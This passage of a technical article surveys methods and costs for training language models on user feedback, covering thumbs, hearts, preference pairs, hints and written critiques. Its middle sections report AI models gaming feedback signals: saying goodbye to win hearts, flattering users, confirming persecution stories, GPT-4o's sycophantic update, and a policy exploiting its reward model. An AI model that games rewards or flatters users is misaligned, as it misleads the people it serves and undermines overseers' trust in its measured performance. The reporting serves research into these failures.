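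In the test closest to real use, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained with KTO on one answer per prompt. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's own 63% of the time, compared with 60% after DPO on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data.

However, the labels in these experiments came from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The researchers counted the chosen answer in each pair as liked and the rejected one as disliked, so hard prompts had the same share of disliked answers as easy ones, which is not the case with real thumbs.

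### What a thumbs-down leaves open

A thumbs-down identifies an answer to avoid but, unlike a preference pair, doesn't identify a better one. When training makes the rejected answer less likely, most of the probability it loses goes to answers that were already common, whether or not they are good, as in the earlier example of a single update.

If users mark down a false explanation of why the sky is blue, for example, the policy gives it less often but doesn't learn which of its other answers is best. For that, it needs thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on those answers too.

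### Treating thumbs as a classification problem

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, offer an alternative called BCO. It trains the policy as a classifier that separates liked answers from disliked ones:

liked: −log σ( βr − δ )

disliked: −w(x) · log σ( δ − βr )

If a liked and a disliked answer share a prompt and w is 1, the sum of these two losses is always greater than the DPO loss on the same pair, because (1 + a)(1 + b) is greater than 1 + ab for any positive a and b. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the training never compares two answers directly.

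BCO differs from KTO in three ways. Its reference point, δ, is midway between the average implicit rewards of liked and disliked answers, which keeps BCO's upper bound close to the DPO loss. Its logarithmic loss gives the largest gradients on the answers that the classifier gets most wrong, where KTO's gradients shrink. Its weight w(x) corrects for the tendency of liked and disliked answers to come from different prompts.

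A model that writes well but codes badly will collect thumbs-ups mainly on writing and thumbs-downs mainly on code. The policy might then learn to avoid code in general instead of bad code. To prevent this, BCO weights each thumbs-down by the chance that the answer was liked divided by the chance that it was disliked, both estimated from the prompt alone. A thumbs-down on a coding answer with a 20% chance of being liked gets a weight of 0.25, while one on a writing answer with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4. The disadvantage is that thumbs-downs count least on the subjects where the model fails most often.

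Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs by treating a top helpfulness score in UltraFeedback as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 1.6-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 12.2% with a plain classifier to 16.2% with both corrections. On ordinary preference pairs, BCO did about as well as DPO. The version published in 2025 also reports consistent improvements with five-point ratings of answers to real users' queries.

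### How many thumbs a comparison is worth

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of one version's answers and 6% of another's. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers per version needed to detect a difference d between two rates that average p:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

This assumes a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. With p at 5.5% and d at 1 percentage point, n is about 8,300, so the two versions together need about 16,600 answers, each recorded as thumbs-up or no thumbs-up.

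Direct comparisons would need far fewer labels. If the same hidden reward determines both thumbs and choices, the gap between 5% and 6% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.19. The better version then wins 54.8% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, and about 850 comparisons are enough to detect that advantage. This is about one comparison for every 20 thumbs, although a rater has to read two answers for each comparison.

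Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes the effect of prompt difficulty. Suppose a user's satisfaction is the sum of the prompt's ease and the answer's quality, and that ease has twice the standard deviation of quality. When two answers share a prompt, ease cancels out and their satisfaction scores differ only by quality. If the prompts are different, the difference in satisfaction has five times the variance, so estimating the average gap equally well takes five times as many ratings.

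In a live test, developers can assign users to model versions at random, so neither version gets easier prompts on average. Random assignment doesn't help when developers train a model on the same thumbs, because the liked answers still come disproportionately from prompts that are easy to answer well.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Products with many users can make up for weak labels by collecting more of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters partly on the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot attached to messages. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active again in the second week, and this link was stronger for hearts than for thumbs-ups.

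Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. At the natural rate, those 100,000 hearts would come from about 100 million messages. The researchers counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like an answer don't react to it.

A smaller Llama model learned to predict whether the last answer in a conversation would get a heart. Its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts predicted changes in how often users gave hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

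The researchers also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took a public set of human comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. As with KTO, though, the labels came from comparisons, so the test did not cover the problem of easy and hard prompts.

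In the final training stage, the policy wrote four candidates per prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. The hearts had replaced human comparisons, but the system still had to generate several candidates. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, limited the heart predictor's influence. Han and colleagues then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

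| Weight of the heart predictor | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is statistically clear, but it amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. By the rule of thumb above, reliably detecting a 10% increase when hearts are this rare takes about 1.7 million answers per version. The true intervals are probably wider, because one user can send many prompts and the calculation treats them all as independent.

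The last two columns show some of the drawbacks. Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the policy learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes did so in every turn, even when the user hadn't finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the higher weight, the policy earned more hearts, but its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons, fell by 16%.

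### Ranking candidates with predicted thumbs

A second team at Meta chose not to optimise predicted thumbs directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of answers. The team also trained models to predict thumbs, hearts and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and found four problems with these predictors.

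First, users rarely give a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question. They save it for the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. Second, thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Third, the ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can predict thumbs well by identifying the use and ignoring the quality of the answer. Fourth, the predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already was before the last answer.

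The second and fourth problems arise because a thumb reflects more than the answer it is attached to. BCO's weights address the third problem. That problem matters less when the predictor ranks several answers to the same prompt, because any bonus that depends only on the type of conversation is the same for all of them. Ranking doesn't remove the preference for flattery, since one answer can be more flattering than another.

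Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictors for thumbs-ups and continued conversations only as additional scores when choosing among candidates for imitation training. They were also cautious because their twelfth release had failed. Its win rate on user conversations, as scored by a reward model, rose to 70.7%, well above the usual range, but a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. That reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons, so policies can exploit this kind of reward model too.

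### Who gives thumbs, and what they reward

Thumbs come from a small, unrepresentative group of users. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. If satisfied users gave a heart to 1 in 200 messages in companionship chats but only 1 in 5,000 in coding chats, each satisfied companionship user would have 25 times as much influence on the reward model as each satisfied programmer.

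Users who do rate answers may reward ones that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a search, using automated classifiers, for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed stories of persecution or wrote personal messages that users sent word for word and later regretted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations for each type of distortion. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

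Comparisons don't fully solve this problem, because a rater who sees two answers can still choose the more flattering one. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the more harmful of two answers.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days. In May, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A small live test before the release had looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Because the update combined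 several changes, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs.

### What users notice and judges miss

If AI judges replaced users because of these biases, they could miss errors that user feedback reveals, as Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They inserted errors into good answers to difficult questions, then asked a model to improve each answer with or without feedback.

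| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "There is a problem" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. Even that small amount of information helped, though much less than a full explanation did.

The researchers then looked at cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only when given an explanation of how to do so. A stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time and otherwise preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. Judges did worst on errors that the models also struggled to find by themselves, where outside feedback is most valuable.

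The study involved no training. A model wrote the feedback on the inserted errors, which made it more reliable than a typical user's. With feedback from real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer even less often, 34% of the time. However, the automatic check of which answers were corrected often disagreed with human annotators.

Whether such information improves a model over time depends partly on what users can see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, let small Qwen models work on simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one set of tasks, the model shopped online for a simulated user who knew whether the purchase was right. In the condition most like a thumbs-up button, the judge accepted only attempts that the user clearly praised. This yielded at most seven training examples in two weeks, all of them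 successes. The average score rose to 42 out of 100, compared with 14 without training and 63 when the judge knew the true outcome. Results varied widely, and two of the five runs barely improved.

Polite replies did more harm than missing ones. With more realistic simulated users, a separate model judged from each user's reply whether the attempt had succeeded. It misclassified remarks such as "thanks for trying" as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on failed attempts. A version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs near the best possible score for two weeks. Those four then declined for unknown reasons, although their training examples were still mostly correct.

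In a second set of tasks, the model served airline and retail customers who couldn't see the database that recorded whether their request had gone through. They often thanked the model sincerely for work it hadn't done, so 80% of the accepted examples were failures. Training on these examples lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so mistaken thanks account for only part of the fall. The models were tiny and the users were simulated, but a real customer who can't check the result has the same problem.

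Thumbs are most useful for things people can judge themselves, such as whether a joke is funny or a program runs. They are much less reliable for a medical explanation or a legal summary, which can be wrong without the user noticing. A thumbs-down is still worth following up in those cases. Developers can draw several new candidates for the same prompt and ask an expert to compare them.

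## What better answers cost to find, rate or supply

Paying a person to compare two short answers can cost a hundred times as much as generating them. When an automatic checker rates the answers instead, generating them is most of the expense. The price of a rating therefore affects how many candidate answers are worth generating, and when it is cheaper to give the model a good answer than to keep sampling until it produces one.

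### A formula for the total

If a developer trains on P prompts, the total cost is roughly

cost = P · (n · s + m · ℓ) + U

Here n is the number of candidates per prompt, s is the cost of sampling one candidate, m is the number of labels per prompt, ℓ is the cost of one label, and U is the cost of updating the models.

Label prices vary widely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. Human labels cost less in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project whose annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Simple classification is cheaper still. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a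 tenth of a cent.

AI labels can also be expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a label requiring about 10,000 tokens costs at most a quarter of a cent on a self-hosted model, but 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro. Geng and colleagues give an older figure of roughly $10,000 for the GPT-4o labels in the original Tülu 3 recipe. Those labels covered 271,000 prompts, at about 4 cents each.

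The price of a candidate depends on its length and the model. A 500-token answer costs about a hundredth of a cent at 25 cents per million tokens, the upper self-hosted price in the sentiment study. It costs three quarters of a cent at $15 per million tokens, the price that Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses for its estimates. The examples below assume half a cent per candidate.

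### Three ways to spend $10,000

Suppose a developer has $10,000 for candidates and labels, and pays for model updates separately. A human comparison costs $1, an AI comparison costs 1 cent, and an automatic checker costs nothing to run. The person or AI judge compares one pair of candidates per prompt. When there are 16 candidates, a reward model picks the two to compare, at negligible cost.

| Source of labels | Prompts with 2 candidates each | Prompts with 16 candidates each | Share of money spent on sampling with 16 |
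|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 9,901 | 9,259 | 7% |
| AI judge | 500,000 | 111,111 | 89% |
| Automatic checker | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 100% |

Drawing 16 candidates per prompt instead of two reduces the number of prompts the budget covers by only about 6% with human raters, compared with 78% with an AI judge and 87.5% with a checker. When labels are expensive, it is therefore better to draw many candidates and rate few of them. If a person rated all 16 candidates at $1 each, the budget would cover 622 prompts.

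A rough way to choose n is to maximize the gain from best-of-n selection divided by the cost per prompt. Under the normal model used earlier, this ratio is highest at about 45 candidates with human labels, four with the AI judge, and two or three with the checker. With human labels, 16 candidates give about 90% of the highest ratio.

The calculation assumes that prompts are plentiful and that the reward model stays reliable on its highest-scoring answers. It also counts only the gain from selection. GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which often justifies drawing more than three candidates per prompt, even when candidates cost money and labels are free.

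### What cheap labels buy

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI labels by spending the same amount on each. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its workers. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation, which covered generating the conversation and both answers, plus 32 votes from an AI judge. At these prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

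Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rates levelled off or fell. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, it did so for none. The best win rates for the Llama model were 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

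Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. The Qwen model's win rate on summarisation was 41% before training, 20% after training on $300 of human data and 52% after $13,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

These results don't isolate the value of a human judgement. The human datasets contained different answers from the synthetic ones, and some of those datasets were years older, so answer quality may explain part of the difference. The win rates also came from an AI judge, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

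The early plateau fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. More labels average out noise but not bias. Banerjee and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that all the synthetic answers came from one small model and offered less and less new information.

### Thirty-two candidates for every label

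In a DeepMind experiment, Asghari and colleagues matched the results of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000, partly by drawing more candidates for each label. They sampled 16 candidates to supply each pair for the simulated rater, then 16 more on a fresh prompt, which the reward model scored for the policy update. That makes 32 candidates per label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels.

The offline algorithm drew only four candidates per label, two for the rater and two for training the policy. But it needed 200,000 labels, so it drew about 800,000 candidates. The costs in the table assume half a cent per candidate for both algorithms and exclude model updates and running the reward models.

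| Price of a label | Offline, 200,000 labels | Information-directed, 20,000 labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $204,000 | $23,200 | 8.8-fold |
| 1 cent | $6,000 | $3,400 | 1.8-fold |
| Free | $4,000 | $3,200 | 1.25-fold |

Using a tenth as many labels saves far more money with human raters than with an AI judge. Choosing the pair by uncertainty required no extra sampling, because the online algorithm that chose pairs at random also drew 32 candidates per label.

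Human raters would be hard to use with the algorithm, which updates the policy after every 64 labels. Lambert describes a small contract for human preference data that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. At $10 per label, each batch would contain about 8,300 labels, enough for 130 updates. If the raters saw new answers only once a week, most of their labels would be for answers from an out-of-date policy. Developers also tend to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. If they discarded a third of all the labels, each remaining label would effectively cost 50% more.

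### How much training time goes on sampling

When checking answers is free, sampling them usually takes up most of the training time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which sampling took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90% of the time in each training step. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), sampling took 100 seconds per step in one setting and 134 in another, which was 65% to 72% of the total. The policy update took about 31 seconds in both.

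The share of time spent sampling answers depends heavily on their length. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, sampling took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. In the second stage, which produced long reasoning, sampling took 81% and 87%. Computing the rewards in the first stage took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. The second stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, imitation training and preference optimisation combined.

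A few very long answers can hold up a whole batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished 99% of its answers within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. In a batch like this, three quarters of the sampling time is spent finishing the last 1% of answers, while many of the processors have little to do.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that sampling time grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidates once the batch was large enough. Faster software can reduce the time per candidate. The April study used speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens quickly and has the main model check them together. Sampling became 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with no visible loss of accuracy, but each whole training step became only about 1.4 times as fast because the other stages took as long as before.

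Long tasks for AI agents cost far more than short answers. Mechanize estimates that 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $480 per task. Using the same task in five training runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells training tasks and argues that cheap ones waste computing power, so it has an interest in a high figure, but developers can easily redo the calculation with other prices.

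The checker also costs money to build. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt such tasks. One short program can check answers to thousands of maths problems with known solutions, but a complicated office task may need its own checker.

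### The price of a rare answer

If each candidate has probability p of being good, finding a good one takes 1/p draws on average. When every candidate needs a label, the expected cost is

(s + ℓ) / p

The table compares this with the price of a written demonstration, assuming that an expert charges $50 for one.

| How the developer judges candidates | Cost per candidate | Cost of one good answer if p is 0.1% | Success rate below which the demonstration is cheaper |
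|---|---|---|---|
| Free checker | $0.005 | $5 | 0.01% |
| AI judge at 1 cent each | $0.015 | $15 | 0.03% |
| Human rater at $1 each | $1.005 | $1,005 | 2% |
| Free checker, 500,000-token attempts | $7.50 | $7,500 | 15% |

An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is worth waiting for if a program can recognise it, but not if a person has to read every attempt. For long agent tasks, a human demonstration costs less than having a person read the model's attempts, even when the model succeeds one time in ten.

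An AI judge can make the search affordable by filtering candidates before a person sees them. Suppose it approves every good answer and 1% of bad ones. Among 1,000 candidates, only one of them good, it would approve the good answer and about ten bad ones. Sampling and AI judging would cost $15, and having a person check the 11 approved answers would cost $11, for a total of $26. If the judge approved 5% of bad answers, the total would rise to $66, more than the cost of the demonstration.

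An answer sampled from the policy, however, is already in a style the policy can produce, and training can reinforce it directly. A demonstration may include steps the policy would never generate. But a demonstration has a known price, while a search may find nothing, and the developer rarely knows p in advance.

Demonstrations are also much cheaper when a stronger model can write them. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid about a quarter of a cent for each grade-school maths solution from GPT-4o, less than the half cent that a candidate costs in these examples. The $50 figure applies when no available model is good enough and an expert has to write the demonstration.

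### Demonstrations before preference training

Imitation training before preference training can teach a model to write a kind of answer it rarely writes at the start. Raghavendra and colleagues tested how much imitation training a model needs, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and 10,000 training examples. When all the examples were preference pairs, DPO improved the model's grade-school maths only modestly. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, without reasoning. DPO led to some step-by-step work, but the model still didn't reliably follow the required format.

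Using under 10% of the examples as demonstrations fixed most of this problem and improved final-answer accuracy in maths by 15% to 20%. The researchers think DPO had struggled because the right style was too far from the starting model. Lowering β, which reduces the penalty for moving away from that model, helped slightly. Demonstrations helped more because they changed the starting model itself.

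Demonstrations alone worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 examples in total, but with more examples it was better to increase the share of preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

However, these counts of examples leave out price, which can differ greatly between demonstrations and preference labels. At GPT-4o's prices, 1,000 demonstrations cost about $2.30 and 9,000 preference labels about $10. If an expert charged $50 per demonstration and raters charged $1 per label, the same demonstrations would cost $50,000 and the labels $9,000. A developer who pays people would therefore want to find the smallest number of demonstrations that prepares the model for preference training, then spend the rest of the budget on preference labels.

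Demonstrations require someone who can write a good answer in a form the model can learn from. An experiment with hints shows that a correct solution can still be bad training data if it reads nothing like the model's own reasoning.

### Partial solutions as hints

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used human-written solutions without training the model to imitate them. POPE stands for privileged on-policy exploration. "Privileged" information is available to the model only during training, and "on-policy" means that the model trains on answers it writes itself.

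The method starts with a problem that the model almost never solves and a correct solution to it. The software adds the beginning of the solution to the prompt as a hint, with an instruction to continue from there. It tries hints of several lengths and keeps the shortest one that leads to at least one success. Training then uses equal numbers of problems with and without hints. An automatic checker rewards correct final answers, and GRPO reinforces only what the model wrote after the hint.

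Qu and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 256 maths problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The last two columns show single-attempt scores on two sets of competition problems.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
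| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitation of hints plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

Hints clearly increased the number of hard problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. But reinforcement learning without hints also did surprisingly well on problems the model had failed 128 times. The untrained model solved a few of these on fresh attempts, so some successes were still due to chance.

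Training the model to imitate the full human solutions lowered its AIME score by 14 points. Qu and colleagues argue that the solutions disrupted the model's own way of reasoning. The same solutions were useful as hints because the model could build on them in its own style.

Hints mattered most when the training set also included easier problems. Adding 1,000 of these cut the single-attempt success rate on the hard problems to 2.2% without hints, but only to 14.0% with them. The researchers attribute the drop to interference, in which training favours problems the model can already solve. In Prakash and Buvanesh's star puzzles, by contrast, easier puzzles that shared a skill with a harder one made it learnable. In a test with just two maths problems, Qu and colleagues also found that a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it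 down.

The main danger is that the model learns to succeed only when it has the hint. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the partial solution, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. They think reworking the early steps helps the model learn to reach the same point by itself.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for this dependence. If the model succeeds with probability p_h when it has the hint, its success rate without the hint is at least

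p_h · exp(−ρ)

where ρ measures how much more likely the hint makes the model's correct solutions, as an average logarithm. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 2, it will succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 6, the guarantee is only 0.12%. A hint that gives away the crucial step can therefore produce many correct answers in training and very little improvement afterwards.

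Hints also require a solution, a model that follows instructions well, and a way to check the result. Many maths datasets already include solutions, but buying 256 of them at $50 each would cost $12,800. Qu and colleagues expect hints to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to understand the solution. Their experiment checked only whether final answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether giving a model the first half of a good essay would help it write better essays.

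### Written feedback

A written critique can turn a bad candidate into a good one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers a prompt, receives a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the revised answer to the original prompt, so that it no longer needs the critique.

Suppose an expert charges $5 for a critique, and each revision based on it has a 20% chance of being correct. The developer can reuse the critique and will need five revisions on average. The corrected answer costs about $5.03 if checking is free, or about $10 if a human checks each revision for $1. Without the critique, at a success rate of 0.1%, the search with human checks would cost over $1,000. The prices and the 20% are assumptions, but a critique can be worth buying even if most revisions based on it fail.

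Another method doesn't need a revised answer at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the messages that people send after reading an answer. In one example, the user asks for only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. The software then shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. The advantage of each token is

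log( probability with the complaint / probability without it )

If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 60% to 6%, the token's advantage is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The explanation is penalized but the correct "yes" is not, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, which contained around 50,000 follow-up messages. The method used one logged answer per message, so it needed no new candidates or paid labels. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval 2, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult prompts, mainly in maths and code.

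The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model with three kinds of help on its reasoning. Giving the model a step-by-step critique of its own attempt led to an average score 16.1 points higher than GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and 5.3 points higher than showing it a reference solution. They explain that a reference solution differs from the model's attempt in both method and wording, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, while a critique can leave those steps alone. Another model wrote the critiques in this experiment, which is much cheaper than hiring an expert but only works if that model can find the mistakes.

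According to Lambert, Cursor used this approach as part of training its Composer 2.5 coding model. A judge model looked for common bugs in the coding model's attempts and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the coding model to behave as if it had seen the hint from the start.

Feedback can also help a model combine qualities that it has never shown in one answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, note that a model's samples rarely receive pure praise. One answer may be correct but redundant, and another compact but full of typos. They train the model to write an answer that fits a given critique, then ask it for one that would receive only praise. The policy itself has to combine the qualities, instead of a reward model adding up points for them. In their pilot experiments, this method matched or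 beat GRPO.

All these methods work only if the model can use the feedback. If it can't solve a problem even after reading what went wrong, the revision will be another bad candidate. Wrong feedback is worse, because it may lead the model to change a correct answer. Users' follow-up messages are free, but they can be as mistaken as their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.
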